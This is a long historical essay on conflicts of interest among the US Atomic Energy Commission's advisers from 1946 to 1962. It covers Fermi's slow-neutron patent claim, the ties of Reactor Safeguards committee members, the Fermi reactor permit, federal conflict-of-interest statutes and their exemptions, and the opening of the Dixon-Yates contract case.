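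Mining companies had a similar opportunity. The Commission was the main customer for American uranium ore, and Homestake's president headed its raw materials committee. A mine owner who knew in advance what the Commission would pay, or where its geologists had found promising ground, could have bought land before others knew its value. This risk is inferred from the committee's subject and membership, which do not show that any member took advantage of it. Publishing the terms removes most of the advantage, because every company learns them at once. The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) did so when it announced its programme for buying domestic raw materials from 1962 to 1966, though any adviser it had consulted beforehand would still have known first.

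### How the Commission spread information to other firms

In its first years, the Commission released much more information for scientists than for manufacturers. By late 1949 it had declassified more than two thousand papers, but only five per cent dealt with industrial technology, according to Physics Today's *AEC News* (1949). The Commission said this was because scientists had pressed for release much harder than engineers had.

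At about the same time, the Commission formed another committee, with members from engineering societies and the business press, to find out how much useful information was still secret. Its working group searched the classified patent files and studied the technology of electromagnetic separation, a wartime method of enriching uranium. According to *AEC Group Reports* (Physics Today, 1951), the group found some valuable items but no "huge amount" of secret information that industry could use. This makes the Parker group's complaint look somewhat exaggerated, though the Commission had had more than two years to release material in the meantime. The search also covered only two areas, and an executive who toured the plants could learn things that were not in the patent files.

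Access widened greatly after Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 and opened the field to private development. By mid-1956 the Commission had issued 912 permits that let private people and companies see secret information useful to industry, 310 of them in the previous six months. It also held seminars and arranged visits for industry representatives. A working group reviewed more than 30,000 technical reports, found that nearly 11,000 no longer needed to be secret, and recommended a lower level of secrecy for more than 8,000 others.

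These measures reduced the value of a seat on a committee, but companies with permits still knew more than those without. For example, the Commission told permit holders the price it would pay for plutonium from private licensees. Anyone working out whether a power reactor would cover its costs needed that figure.

Congress worried more about contractors than about advisers. *Incentives & Awards*, a 1976 government paper on the history of atomic patents, explains that in 1954 Congress feared harmful monopolies because relatively few contractors had access to the secret technology. Congress therefore gave the government ownership of inventions made under its contracts, unless the government waived that right, and required some patent holders to license their inventions to others.

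General Electric's position shows why Congress was concerned. The company operated Hanford, and by 1956 it had joined Pacific Gas and Electric in a plan to build a small power reactor without government money. A contractor's engineers worked at a plant every week, which gave them a much larger advantage than an adviser who might see it for a day or two. Rules for advisory committees could not have removed that advantage.

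### Fermi's slow-neutron patent

The dispute over Enrico Fermi's patent began with an experiment at the University of Rome in October 1934. Fermi put a block of paraffin wax between a neutron source and several target elements, and the radioactivity he could produce in them rose sharply. Hydrogen in the wax slowed the neutrons, and slow neutrons are more likely to react with nuclei. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) traces the history of the patent on this process over the next two decades.

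The Rome group applied for an American patent on 3 October 1935 and received it on 2 July 1940. Seven scientists had a share, including Emilio Segrè, Franco Rasetti and Bruno Pontecorvo. An eighth share went to the company of Gabriello Giannini, a former student of Fermi's who handled the business side. The patent became far more valuable after December 1942, when Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, using graphite to slow the neutrons. Wartime officials used existing patents such as this one on the promise of later payment, but the government got eighteen Los Alamos patents based on Fermi's work for a symbolic dollar.

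The price of the slow-neutron patent changed many times before the inventors received any money.

| Date | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 1944 | About $450,000 | Price Fermi was willing to consider for an outright sale |
| October 1945 | About $900,000 | Figure agreed between Giannini and Vannevar Bush, head of the wartime research office |
| June 1946 | At least $450,000 | Offer by the inventors' lawyer to the government's patent officer |
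| October 1948 | $1.9 million | Formal claim: $1 million plus $100,000 a year until the patent expired in 1957 |
| August 1950 | $10 million | Suit in the Court of Claims |
| 1951 | About a third of the 1945 figure | Inventors' proposal for a lump sum |
| July 1953 | $300,000 | Settlement |

Fermi's conflict of interest arose partly from timing. If Bush had paid in 1945 or 1946, Fermi would have joined the General Advisory Committee with no claim outstanding. Instead, the file passed to the new Commission in January 1947, the month Fermi's committee first met. The Commission had no rules for such claims until June 1948, largely because critics in and outside Congress kept attacking the Act's treatment of patents. When Giannini's company filed on 13 October 1948, Fermi was advising the agency that would have to pay him. An eighth of $1.9 million would have been $237,500.

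The Patent Compensation Board, which heard such claims, had little independence from the Commission because, under the 1946 Act, it consisted of Commission employees. They had to consider how useful and new an invention was, how much of it federal money had paid for, what it had cost the owner and how much the programme had used it.

### Committee membership as an obstacle

The first official objection to Fermi's double role came in June 1949 from Bennett Boskey, a lawyer in the Commission's general counsel's office. Boskey opposed the inventors' claim on almost every ground. He denied that the slow-neutron method was essential to making fissionable material or was the basic process behind the bomb. He argued that the peace treaty with Italy weakened the position of the inventors who were still Italian citizens. He also argued that government employees could not sue over patents and that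 the criminal code barred them from pressing claims against the United States. Congress had exempted the committee's members from that part of the code, but not for payment in matters that directly involved the Commission.

Fermi wrote to the Commission's general counsel, Joseph Volpe, that the point "came to me as a complete surprise". Volpe asked the Department of Justice for an opinion. In November 1949 the department replied that Fermi had committed no crime, but that he did have a conflict of interest and his place on the committee should have kept him from presenting the claim. In the department's view, the conflict also invalidated his associates' claims, so Segrè and Rasetti stood to lose money even though neither sat on the committee.

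Fermi was so exasperated that he considered resigning. He told Segrè that he had joined the negotiations reluctantly and would probably never have started them for himself alone. In April 1950 he wrote to the inventors' lawyer that he would rather let his term run out, because people might misread a sudden departure and it could damage the claim. Meanwhile the Commission had pressed for a change in the law, and Congress passed a bill that allowed committee members to bring patent suits, although the conflict of interest remained.

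Fermi's term ended in July 1950 and he did not seek another. Turchetti cites the patent dispute and the committee's bitter division over the hydrogen bomb as reasons, but acknowledges that nobody knows how much each mattered. By the time he left, Fermi had served on the committee for about 21 months with a formal claim open.

There is little sign that the claim affected his advice. In principle, reactors that relied on slow neutrons made his patent look more important. But the committee's reactor specialists favoured two designs in 1947, and one of them, Argonne's fast breeder, did not slow its neutrons. This evidence is indirect and predates the formal claim.

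His position on the committee gave the Commission's lawyers one more argument against paying. The inventors' standing fell further in August 1950, when Giannini and the lawyer sued for $10 million, hoping to attract press attention. Fermi protested that such a figure would reflect very badly on them all. Less than a month later Pontecorvo, who worked at Britain's Harwell laboratory, fled to the Soviet Union. The remaining inventors had to answer questions about him and were soon ready to settle on whatever terms they could get.

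The Commission announced on 31 July 1953 that it would pay $300,000. Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953) describes the payment as compensation for the partial loss of the patent and its unauthorised use by the Commission and the wartime project. Each inventor kept about $28,000 after tax, except Pontecorvo, whose share went into a bank account because he was officially missing.

Turchetti concludes that officials exploited the Pontecorvo affair to get a lower price for the patent. His evidence comes largely from the papers of two of the inventors, Fermi and Amaldi, so it shows the claimants' frustration better than the Commission's reasons. Boskey had disputed the patent's importance more than a year before Pontecorvo disappeared, and a cautious agency might have bargained for a lower price even without the affair.

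### Seaborg's plutonium patents

Seaborg's position was much like Fermi's, but his claim seems to have caused less trouble. At Berkeley in the early 1940s, he, Segrè, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl studied an isotope of plutonium that could sustain a chain reaction. The work led to five patent applications: one on the substance, two on chemical methods of producing it and two on its uses. *Patents* (2015), a list of Seaborg's inventions, gives a filing date of 27 December 1945 for a patent on producing, separating and purifying plutonium. The Patent Office did not issue it until June 1965, when Seaborg was the Commission's chairman.

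Glenn Seaborg served on the General Advisory Committee from 1946 to 1950, according to the Library of Congress's guide to the *Papers of Glenn Theodore Seaborg*. Turchetti notes that the plutonium patents were among the few cases before the compensation board by March 1950. Two of the committee's original nine members therefore had an interest in claims against the Commission at about the same time. The Justice Department's reasoning about Fermi should have applied equally to Seaborg, but Turchetti mentions no objection to Seaborg's membership.

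According to Segrè's memoirs, the Commission first tried to get the plutonium patents for nothing. Turchetti writes that the board compensated only Seaborg's group, for plutonium, and Fermi's, and he puts the total cost of the patents at $700,000. If he is right, Seaborg's group received about $400,000. That figure is an estimate, because *Incentives & Awards* instead counts four major claims settled for less than $1 million altogether, including one for a uranium enrichment process. On either count, the payments were small compared with the billions of dollars' worth of reactors and enriched uranium that the inventions helped to produce.

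The companies may have gained more from the patents than the inventors did. Turchetti argues that once the Commission had bought the rights, it could license firms such as General Electric and Westinghouse to use the processes. In a companion article, Turchetti points out that after 1946 holders of patents on making isotopes could seek payment only from the Commission, and that new inventors had lost the incentive to develop such methods.

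### Did the Commission need these advisers?

The usual defence of industry's role was that the Commission needed companies to build and run its plants, so it had to talk to them first. Du Pont, for example, had left the programme after the war, and Time suspected that it feared being called a "merchant of death" again. At about the time the Parker group reported, the Commission announced that du Pont would survey the programme before deciding whether to return. It returned in 1950. A company could hardly have judged a job as large as the Savannah River plant without seeing secret work, and the government got the plant it wanted.

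The defence also holds for the question the Commission put to Parker and his colleagues. In 1948 large corporations were spending nothing of their own on atomic research, and many had refused to take part, so it was sensible to ask them why. But the Commission did not have to limit the plant tours and briefings to a small circle of executives for so long. It later used permits and seminars to let in hundreds of firms while still protecting military secrets. Lewis Strauss, its chairman from 1953 to 1958, told his fellow Commissioners that their earlier industrial advisory committee had not been a success. He wanted the members of any new committee to serve in rotation, which would also have shared out the access.

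The patent claims were unrelated to the Commission's need for industry. The Commission needed Fermi and Seaborg because they understood reactors and plutonium, and they held patents for the same reason. Barring patent holders from the committee would have excluded two of its best scientists. A quick settlement would have removed the conflict while letting them serve. At the price Bush discussed in 1945, Fermi would have received about $112,500 before tax and could have joined the committee with no outstanding claim.

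## How reactor safety reviewers were tied to the industry they reviewed

A scientist on the General Advisory Committee could help his own university win money or a machine. Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gave opinions on specific applicants. After Congress opened atomic power to private owners in 1954, a company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to load fuel and run it. A reviewer could go easy on his employer's plant or hard on a competitor's, and even if he was impartial, he would see the competitor's design. If he was too lenient, the people living near the site would bear the risk.

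Formally the committee only advised. The Commissioners kept for themselves the job of weighing safety against the rest of the programme. In practice its opinion counted for a great deal, as Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, show from the Commission's files. James Ramey, staff director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, told Commission staff in 1956 that it was "more powerful than any statutory committee". (Mazuzan and Walker were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the Commission's safety work, and they say that it placed no restrictions on them.)

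The committee also had few written rules. Edward Teller, its first chairman, called its method a "simple procedure". The designers imagined the worst possible accident and planned equipment to prevent it, and the committee then tried to think of a worse one. According to *Meeting of the Sectional N-6 Committee with ACRS Members* (Graham, 1960), in January 1960 the committee still had no documented criteria for judging whether a reactor was safe and decided case by case. Outsiders who suspected bias therefore had no standard against which to check a decision.

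### The members in 1956

The table shows the thirteen members and their employers as the Atomic Energy Commission listed them in July 1956. The last column covers the running of Commission laboratories but not smaller research contracts.

| Member | Employer | Employer's tie to Commission laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| C. Rogers McCullough (chairman) | Monsanto Chemical | Ran Mound Laboratory, Ohio |
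| I. B. Johns | Monsanto Chemical | Ran Mound Laboratory, Ohio |
| Mark Mills | University of California, Livermore | Ran Livermore, Berkeley and Los Alamos |
| Manson Benedict | MIT | Shared in Brookhaven |
| Harvey Brooks | Harvard | Shared in Brookhaven |
| Abel Wolman | Johns Hopkins | Shared in Brookhaven |
| Hymer Friedell | Western Reserve University | Participating institution at Argonne |
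| R. L. Doan | Phillips Petroleum | None listed, but he worked at Idaho Falls, home of the Commission's reactor testing station |
| Willard Conner | Hercules Powder | None listed |
| Kenneth Osborn | Allied Chemical and Dye | None listed |
| Donald Rogers | Allied Chemical and Dye | None listed |
| Reuel Stratton | Travelers Insurance | None listed |
| Harry Wexler | US Weather Bureau | None (government agency) |

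Six of the thirteen members worked for a company or university that ran or helped run a Commission laboratory. Six, including both Monsanto men, worked for chemical, explosives or oil companies. None worked for a utility, or for General Electric or Westinghouse, which were designing the first large power reactors. The members therefore had closer ties to the Commission and its contractors than to the utilities applying for permits. Eight of the thirteen were still serving in 1960, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS Committee Membership List*.

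McCullough (1959) explained in *Assistance to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards from National Laboratories*, a letter to the Commission's chairman, that subcommittees screened applications first because the committee's members all had "responsible private positions" and little time. A subcommittee was too small to cover every discipline, so the committee also often brought in specialists from the national laboratories, which depended on the Commission.

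### The Fermi reactor

The best-documented application came from the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by Detroit Edison. It wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, later named after Enrico Fermi, at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. Liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water, would cool the reactor.

The company began talking to the Commission's staff in late 1954, more than a year before it applied. In March and April 1955 its engineers met a subcommittee of Brooks, Benedict and Rogers. They gave the site preliminary approval and did not insist on a prototype somewhere more remote, but they urged more testing. The full committee was more doubtful in June and warned that nobody had confirmed the company's safety calculations by experiment.

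That November an experiment went wrong at the Commission's own small breeder reactor in Idaho, which Argonne ran. Under some conditions the reactor's chain reaction had tended to speed up dangerously as it grew hotter. During a test of this behaviour an operator shut the reactor down by a slow method instead of a fast one, and part of the core melted within two seconds. The company applied for its permit in January 1956, and the subcommittee went to Detroit in March to question its designers about possible meltdowns.

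On 3 June the full committee heard from the company and then deliberated in private. McCullough reported the committee's unanimous view in a letter of 6 June. The members knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at the site, but there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run there without danger to the public. They doubted that the Commission's research would provide the evidence by the time the company wanted to start the reactor. They asked for experiments to explain the Idaho reactor's behaviour, studies of whether the containment building would survive a meltdown, and faster work on a larger experimental breeder.

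The committee's letter was unanimous, but Brooks told the staff on 21 June that it was a compromise. He was about 95 per cent confident that the proposed experiments would settle the safety questions, while some colleagues were only 50 per cent confident. Some members wanted a remote prototype whatever the experiments showed. Brooks did not know whether the Commission should issue the permit. He thought the committee's duty was to take the most cautious view of the danger and leave the Commission to decide how much risk the project was worth.

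The Commission's staff agreed that the evidence was incomplete but expected to have it before the company needed an operating licence. On 1 August the Commissioners voted three to one for a conditional construction permit. Before casting the vote against, Thomas Murray asked McCullough whether the committee had changed its mind, and McCullough said it had not. A week later McCullough wrote to his colleagues that, in his view, the Commission had not gone against their advice, because it clearly meant to tie its breeder research to the project. The committee's letter had given the Commission a serious warning but had not advised it to refuse the permit.

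Murray read the warning letter's conclusions to a House subcommittee in June, partly to support a request for research money. The Commission then offered the letter to the Joint Committee with a request for confidentiality, which the Joint Committee refused. The Commission also refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. It made the letter public only on 9 October, after three trade unions had challenged the permit. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, had told the House subcommittee in June, while the application was still pending, that he intended to go to the ground-breaking.

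### What Congress changed in 1957

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, ordered a study of the Commission's licensing, and its findings shaped a law that took effect the next year. That law, *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957), made the safeguards committee a statutory body of up to fifteen members. The Commission appointed them for four-year terms, and they elected their own chairman. They received daily pay for committee work, plus travel and other expenses, so they still needed their outside jobs.

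The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards now had to review every application to build or run a power reactor or a large test reactor, and its report became public unless secrecy rules prevented it. The Commission had to hold a hearing on each such application. These changes let outsiders read the committee's advice before a decision became final. The committee also told the Commission's chairman that from May 1959 it would not consider a case unless it received the applicant's hazards report at least thirty days before the meeting (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1959).

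Congress mostly loosened the rules on conflicts of interest. It gave the safeguards committee the same exemption from parts of the conflict-of-interest statutes that the General Advisory Committee already had. The provisions that set up the safeguards committee contain no rule for a member whose employer or client had applied for a licence.

### McCullough's two jobs

None of the thirteen reviewers in the Fermi case worked for the applicant, so none had an obvious reason to step aside, and Mazuzan and Walker mention no withdrawals. A reviewer's employer could still have been among the forty-two utilities, manufacturers and engineering firms in the group that designed the reactor. Henry Gomberg of the University of Michigan, one of the applicant's consultants, sat on a Commission committee, but it advised on distributing radioactive isotopes and had no say over reactors.

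In other cases, the committee did review reactors at its members' own institutions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Compilation of Reports of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 1957-1984* (1985) includes the committee's reviews of a reactor at MIT and another at Brookhaven. The committee gave its formal advice collectively, so an approval alone would not show how a member with a tie to the institution had behaved.

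The clearest documented conflict involved McCullough himself. In late summer 1956 he took leave from Monsanto to become the Commission's deputy director for hazards evaluation, a post he held until mid-1957. His office analysed the safety of proposed reactors and sent its analyses to the safeguards committee for an independent opinion. He remained the committee's chairman throughout, so he was helping to run both the staff review and the review meant to check it. He could also expect to return afterwards to Monsanto, a Commission contractor. Some committee members were uneasy about the arrangement.

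The double role mattered in November, when the Commissioners considered giving the Joint Committee the safeguards committee's reports on two other reactors, planned by Consolidated Edison and Commonwealth Edison. The Commission's general manager said that McCullough opposed releasing them. When McCullough telephoned the other members, they agreed that Congress should have the reports, though most did not want this to become routine. To his credit, he passed on their view even though it differed from his own. But the Commission had at first relied on a man on its own payroll to judge what its outside advisers thought.

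### The Neilands letters, 1963

On 20 May 1963 the Berkeley scientist J. B. Neilands wrote to Robert Lowenstein, the Commission's director of licensing and regulation. Lowenstein had already told him who sat on the safeguards committee. Neilands asked what qualified three members, Stratton, Rogers and Charles Williams, for their posts. He also named five others and asked whether any had received Commission grants or contracts, directly or through a university or other institution. Finally, he asked how many of those serving had earlier been consultants or advisers to the Commission.

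The file contains a draft reply dated 6 June, which describes the careers of the first three men in some detail. Rogers had recently left Allied Chemical to work as a private consultant, and Williams and Stratton worked for the insurers Liberty Mutual and Travelers. The draft is much vaguer about money. The staff had "not conducted a search of the records", but thought it probable that a number of members had advised the Commission before and equally probable that a number, including those Neilands had named, had received grants or contracts. The staff ended by pointing out that members were subject to federal conflict-of-interest law, which by then included the new rules of 1962.

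A routing slip shows that the draft was still circulating in the office on 12 June, so the letter Neilands received may have differed. The draft still shows that the officials in charge of licensing expected such ties to be common and had no list of them at hand. They could have answered part of the last question from the Commission's own publications. The 1956 report lists William Ergen of the Oak Ridge laboratory and Henry Newson of Duke University, both on the safeguards committee in 1960, as members of other Commission advisory groups.

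Telling Neilands that members were subject to the law also did not answer his question about who had been paid. Under the committee's bylaws at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, today's members must file financial disclosures, take ethics training every year and avoid even the appearance of a conflict.

### The licensing boards

Lowenstein had also told Neilands who served on the Commission's new licensing boards, which Congress authorised in 1962 to hold hearings on reactor applications. Each board had three members, one experienced in administrative procedure and usually two with technical training. The Commission could review the boards' decisions. Some of the technical members came from laboratories and universities, which also supplied members of the safeguards committee.

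A tie was potentially more serious on a board, because its members ruled on a case after hearing the opposing sides. The Commission's regulatory staff took part in the hearings, so a physicist from a contractor's laboratory could end up judging the arguments of the agency that funded his laboratory. The way the Commission chose the boards created this risk, but the risk is not evidence that a member favoured anyone. Neilands directed his questions about money only at the safeguards committee.

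### Could the Commission have found reviewers without ties?

In 1956 Anderson accused the Commission of "star chamber" proceedings because it had kept the committee's letter secret, and Representative Chet Holifield wanted safety judgements separated from the promotion of atomic power. Both treated the committee as more trustworthy than the Commission, and the critics in Congress did not complain about who employed the committee's members. Neilands's questions raised a separate concern, that the outside check on the Commission might depend on the Commission's money.

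The usual defense of these ties was that nobody without them knew enough. This was largely true of reactor physics in the 1950s, because there were few experts and most worked for contractors. The defense is weaker for the committee's other work. Wexler, who knew meteorology, came from the Weather Bureau, and Stratton, who knew industrial accidents, came from an insurance company. Insurers also have a financial reason to worry about accidents, so an insurer's engineer is a useful counterweight to a manufacturer's.

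The Commission could also hire people full time. Its hazards staff had one reactor engineer and one reactor physicist when it joined the licensing division in 1955, and fourteen professionals within a year. But in the Fermi case these government employees favoured the permit, while part-time advisers with outside jobs urged caution. The staff worked for an agency that was supposed to both build up and regulate the industry, and removing the advisers' private ties would not have eased the pressure that this dual role created.

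The committee opposed the Commission's staff at other times too. In 1960 the licensing division drafted criteria for choosing reactor sites, and the committee declined to recommend them as a regulation. Leslie Silverman, then the committee's chairman, wrote in a letter now titled *Evaluation of Reactor Sites* that the document could become a useful technical contribution. Reactor builders had given the committee a reputation for obstruction well before this, and Teller recalled friends calling it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention".

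These episodes show that advisers with ties could be independent of the agency that appointed them, but they are a poor test of whether members would have been as strict with their own employers. No member worked for the applicant in the Fermi case, and the extra breeder research that the committee wanted would mainly have benefited Argonne, whose operator employed none of the thirteen members.

David Ward, the committee's chairman in 1985, wrote in the foreword to its collected reports that it had approved licences for every plant in the country, often with caveats. A committee too close to the industry might have produced that record, but so might a strict one, because applicants usually changed their designs before it gave a final opinion. Harold Price, the Commission's chief licensing official, told the Commissioners in 1956 that his staff and the committee argued back and forth and revised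 the conditions until both were satisfied.

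## The law before 1962 and the exemption for atomic advisers

The conflict-of-interest law that the Commission's staff mentioned to Neilands in 1963 was only a few months old. Until then, the Commission's advisers had worked under criminal statutes that made no allowance for part-time service. In 1946 Congress exempted members of the Commission's committees from some of these statutes, and in 1959 it loosened the rules further for people on university salaries. It never granted an exemption from section 434, which the Supreme Court applied in 1961 when it refused to enforce one of the Commission's power contracts.

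### What the statutes forbade

The main rules were five sections of Title 18, the federal criminal code. *Preventing Conflicts of Interest on the Part of Advisors and Consultants*, a White House memorandum to the heads of departments and agencies, explained them while they were still in force. The table gives an invented example of each rule.

| Section | What a government employee could not do | Example |
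|---|---|---|
| 281 | Take pay for services in a contract, claim or other matter before a federal agency in which the United States had an interest | A professor presents his university's research proposal to an agency as part of his job |
| 283 | Act as agent or attorney for someone else's claim against the government, or help with it, paid or unpaid | An engineer helps his company to claim extra costs |
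| 284 | Represent such a claimant within two years of leaving, if the claim was directly connected with his government work | A former adviser represents an inventor whose patent he had examined for the government |
| 434 | Act for the government in business with a firm in whose profits or contracts he had an interest | A company's vice-president negotiates with it on the government's behalf |
| 1914 | Take private pay in connection with his government service | A company pays an executive a bonus for sitting on a federal committee |

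Congress had passed most of these laws in the Civil War period to deal with profiteers, according to the reporter John Finney. The White House described section 281 as aimed largely at people who sold their influence to get favours for private business or misused official position or information. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) filed Finney's article with Houston's *Conflicts of Interest* (1962), a memorandum by the agency's general counsel.

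A flat ban suits that purpose when the official has only one job. A full-time government clerk has no honest reason to take a company's money for steering its contract through an agency. But a professor who runs a laboratory may seek government contracts as an ordinary part of his job. Once he became an adviser, the statutes covered him even if he took no government pay, and however few days he served. Members of the General Advisory Committee (GAC) met on only about 11 to 16 days a year, but their appointments ran all year. On a strict reading, a member was a government employee on every working day at his university, and his university salary could become illegal pay when he went to an agency to renew a contract.

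The Attorney General eventually interpreted section 281 more leniently, advising that it bound occasional advisers only on the days they worked for the government, unless that work took up a substantial part of their appointment or was their main livelihood. Section 1914 also posed little risk to them, because an employer could ordinarily keep paying a normal salary through as many as 30 days of government service a year, on the assumption that the money was not for that service. But section 434 applied throughout an adviser's term, including the days he spent at his regular job.

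### The exemption of 1946

Congress dealt with part of this problem before the Commission began operating. Section 12(c) of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act (*An Act for the development and control of atomic energy*) let members of the GAC and the Commission's other advisory boards serve "without regard to" three existing provisions. These provisions, two in the criminal code and one in a 1944 law on settling war contracts, were the forerunners of sections 281, 283 and 284.

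The same sentence contained an exception that kept the old bans on pay for any "particular matter" that directly involved the Commission or in which it had a direct interest. A particular matter is a specific piece of government business, such as a contract or a claim. The committee members' freedom therefore depended on which agency they dealt with and whether anyone was paying them.

A physicist on the GAC could negotiate a Navy research contract for his university while drawing his university salary, so long as the Commission had no direct interest in it. He could also help a colleague with a claim against the government without pay. But if he negotiated a contract with the Commission itself, the ban on pay applied. The exemption helped advisers least where their conflicts of interest were greatest, because the Commission partly funded so many of their employers. The exception for matters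 of direct interest to the Commission also allowed Bennett Boskey, the Commission lawyer, to argue in 1949 that Fermi could not press his patent claim.

The exemption was narrow in two other ways. It covered only committee members, not scientists whom the Commission hired individually as consultants. It also left in place the rules that became sections 434 and 1914, so a committee member still could not act for the government in business with his own company or take private pay for his committee work.

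The 1946 exemption is therefore hard to see as blanket permission for self-dealing. Congress seems to have wanted to stop laws against influence-peddling from driving away scientists who had other jobs, while keeping some protection for the Commission's own contracts. But the exemption did not address advice that favoured a member's employer. A member who recommended more money for university research in general was probably not transacting business with any university, and the bans on outside representation did not cover what he told the Commission.

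### The same exemption in 1954

Congress repeated the exemption in section 163 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which cited sections 281, 283 and 284 by their newer numbers and kept the exception for Commission matters unchanged.

The exception now mattered more, because the 1954 Act allowed private companies to own reactors under licence. A company's licence application was a particular matter directly involving the Commission, just as a laboratory contract was. An advisory board member who presented his company's application as a salaried executive therefore ran the same legal risk as a professor negotiating a research contract. In 1957 Congress extended section 163 to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, so both the exemption and the exception applied to its members.

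### The strict opinion and the amendment of 1959

On 10 March 1959 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the rest of the executive branch, gave the Commission an opinion on its advisers. The best evidence of how strict it was comes from the CIA, which had reviewed its own advisory committees in 1959 and found no problem with conflicts of interest. The CIA grew worried because the Commission's ruling was more stringent. In February 1962 Houston, who thought the CIA's situation was different, was still asking the Justice Department whether the agency had to follow the stricter rule. The department told him to carry on as before until the President issued new regulations.

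Houston did not say what the opinion required. One likely problem was a professor's ordinary salary. If part of it counted as pay for work on a Commission contract, the exemption did not protect him, and a university could hardly send its best-informed scientist to discuss its own laboratory.

Congress removed this difficulty for universities within months. On 26 August the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held a hearing on a bill to amend three sections of the 1954 Act, including section 163. The hearing, published as *Amending Atomic energy act and authorization of Stanford accelerator project* (1959), also covered a plan for a large particle accelerator at Stanford. The bill became law on 21 September as *Public Law 86-300* (1959). One of its two sections added cross-references to the Commission's licensing powers. The other changed the exception in section 163 so that it barred pay only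 "from a source other than a nonprofit educational institution".

The amendment may have been a direct answer to the March opinion, but this is an inference from the dates and from the new wording, which would have solved the problem that a strict reading created for professors. Houston did not connect the two, and Congress gave no reason in the statute. University advisers had faced the same difficulty since 1946, so someone could have proposed the change without the opinion.

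A professor's university salary could no longer put him in breach of section 281 when he dealt with the Commission, but a company executive's salary still could. There was a reasonable case for treating them differently. The old statutes were aimed at people who enriched themselves, but universities generally took no fee for running the Commission's laboratories, and a professor's pay did not usually rise with the size of a contract.

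The amendment treated a professor's institutional interest as harmless, even though universities also competed for the Commission's money and this was the most common kind of conflict on the GAC. In 1948, for example, Rabi and Seaborg backed rival accelerators without any obvious prospect of personal profit.

The amendment covered a professor's salary but not the fees he earned by consulting for a company. A non-profit research company was not necessarily an educational institution. Associated Universities, which ran Brookhaven, could have argued that it was one or that it was not.

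Two years later, Congress wrote a similar exemption for the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal law, gives the wording from before Congress rewrote it in 1998. This exemption was broader than the Commission's. It covered individual consultants as well as committee members, and it lifted section 1914 and many other employment restrictions along with sections 281, 283 and 284. But it kept the same basic condition that advisers could not take outside pay for a particular matter in which the agency was directly interested, unless the pay came from a nonprofit educational institution.

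The U.S. Code's *Advisory committees* (2020) still contained the Commission's version, although the Commission no longer existed. Congress had replaced the statutes that version refers to, sections 281, 283 and 284, for nearly everyone in 1962, and had abolished the General Advisory Committee in 1977.

### A professor and an executive on the same committee

Suppose two men sit on a Commission advisory board for ten days a year. One directs a laboratory at a private university, and the other is research director of a chemical company. Both employers have research contracts with the Commission. In the spring of 1959, each man visits a Commission office as part of his salaried job to negotiate the next year's contract.

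Section 281 banned paid services in relation to a contract before an agency. Section 163 exempted board members from the ban, except for pay in connection with a particular matter that directly involved the Commission. A contract with the Commission was such a matter, so on a strict reading both men broke the law. They could have argued that a salary covering dozens of duties was not pay for one negotiation, and pointed out that neither was advising the government that day. But few universities or companies would have wanted to test those arguments in a criminal court.

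In the spring of 1960 they make the same trip. The professor is now safe because a nonprofit educational institution pays his salary, but the executive still faces the same risk. If the executive's company also pays the professor to help with its proposal, the professor is at risk again, because the White House thought section 281 could cover preparing a proposal as well as presenting it.

The amendment makes no difference in some other situations:

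| What each man does | Professor | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiates his employer's Navy contract, in which the Commission has no direct interest | Exempt in both years | Exempt in both years |
| Helps a colleague with a claim against the Commission, without pay | Exempt in both years | Exempt in both years |
| Draws his normal salary while at board meetings | Ordinarily allowed | Ordinarily allowed |
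| Negotiates for the Commission with his own employer | Doubtful under section 434 | Forbidden by section 434 |

The professor's legal position in the last row is uncertain because section 434 concerned dealings with a "business entity", a term that does not obviously include a university. The White House later told agencies to treat universities and other non-profit bodies as business entities, but presented this as good policy that went beyond the statute's literal language.

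Section 434, in the last row, mattered most for the quality of the government's decisions because it restricted what an adviser did for the government, while sections 281 and 283 mostly restricted what he did for his outside employer. The Supreme Court soon interpreted section 434 broadly.

### The Dixon-Yates contract

The Dixon-Yates case began with a dispute over who should build power plants in Tennessee. The Eisenhower administration wanted private companies or local communities to build more of them, and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to build fewer. In late 1953 the Bureau of the Budget refused TVA the money for a new plant that would have served Memphis. TVA's general manager warned that without the plant, TVA would have to supply less electricity to the Commission, whose uranium plants used a great deal.

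The Bureau's solution was for the Commission to buy power from a new private plant. The Commission was reluctant, and its incoming general manager, Kenneth Nichols, pointed out in January 1954 that private power would cost more than TVA's and that its supply would be less certain. But the Bureau wanted the talks to continue, and two utility executives, Edgar Dixon of Middle South Utilities and Eugene Yates of the Southern Company, offered to build the plant near Memphis. The plant would cost about $100 million and deliver 600,000 kilowatts to TVA on the Commission's account.

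The conflict of interest involved Adolphe Wenzell, a vice-president and director of the investment bank First Boston. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co* (1961) describes his role. He had first worked for the Bureau in 1953, when he spent four months studying how much the government subsidised TVA. He took no government salary, only $10 a day and his travel costs. First Boston kept paying his salary and a bonus based on the business he brought in. His report made recommendations that nobody had asked for, including that private or municipal plants should meet future demand in TVA's area. He later showed it to First Boston's chairman, although the Bureau's director had told him not to show it to anyone.

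### Wenzell's two roles

In January 1954 the Bureau asked Wenzell back to advise on the interest costs of the proposed plant. He again kept his job at First Boston, which was already arranging financing for another private power company with a Commission contract. First Boston was therefore an obvious candidate to do the same for Dixon and Yates.

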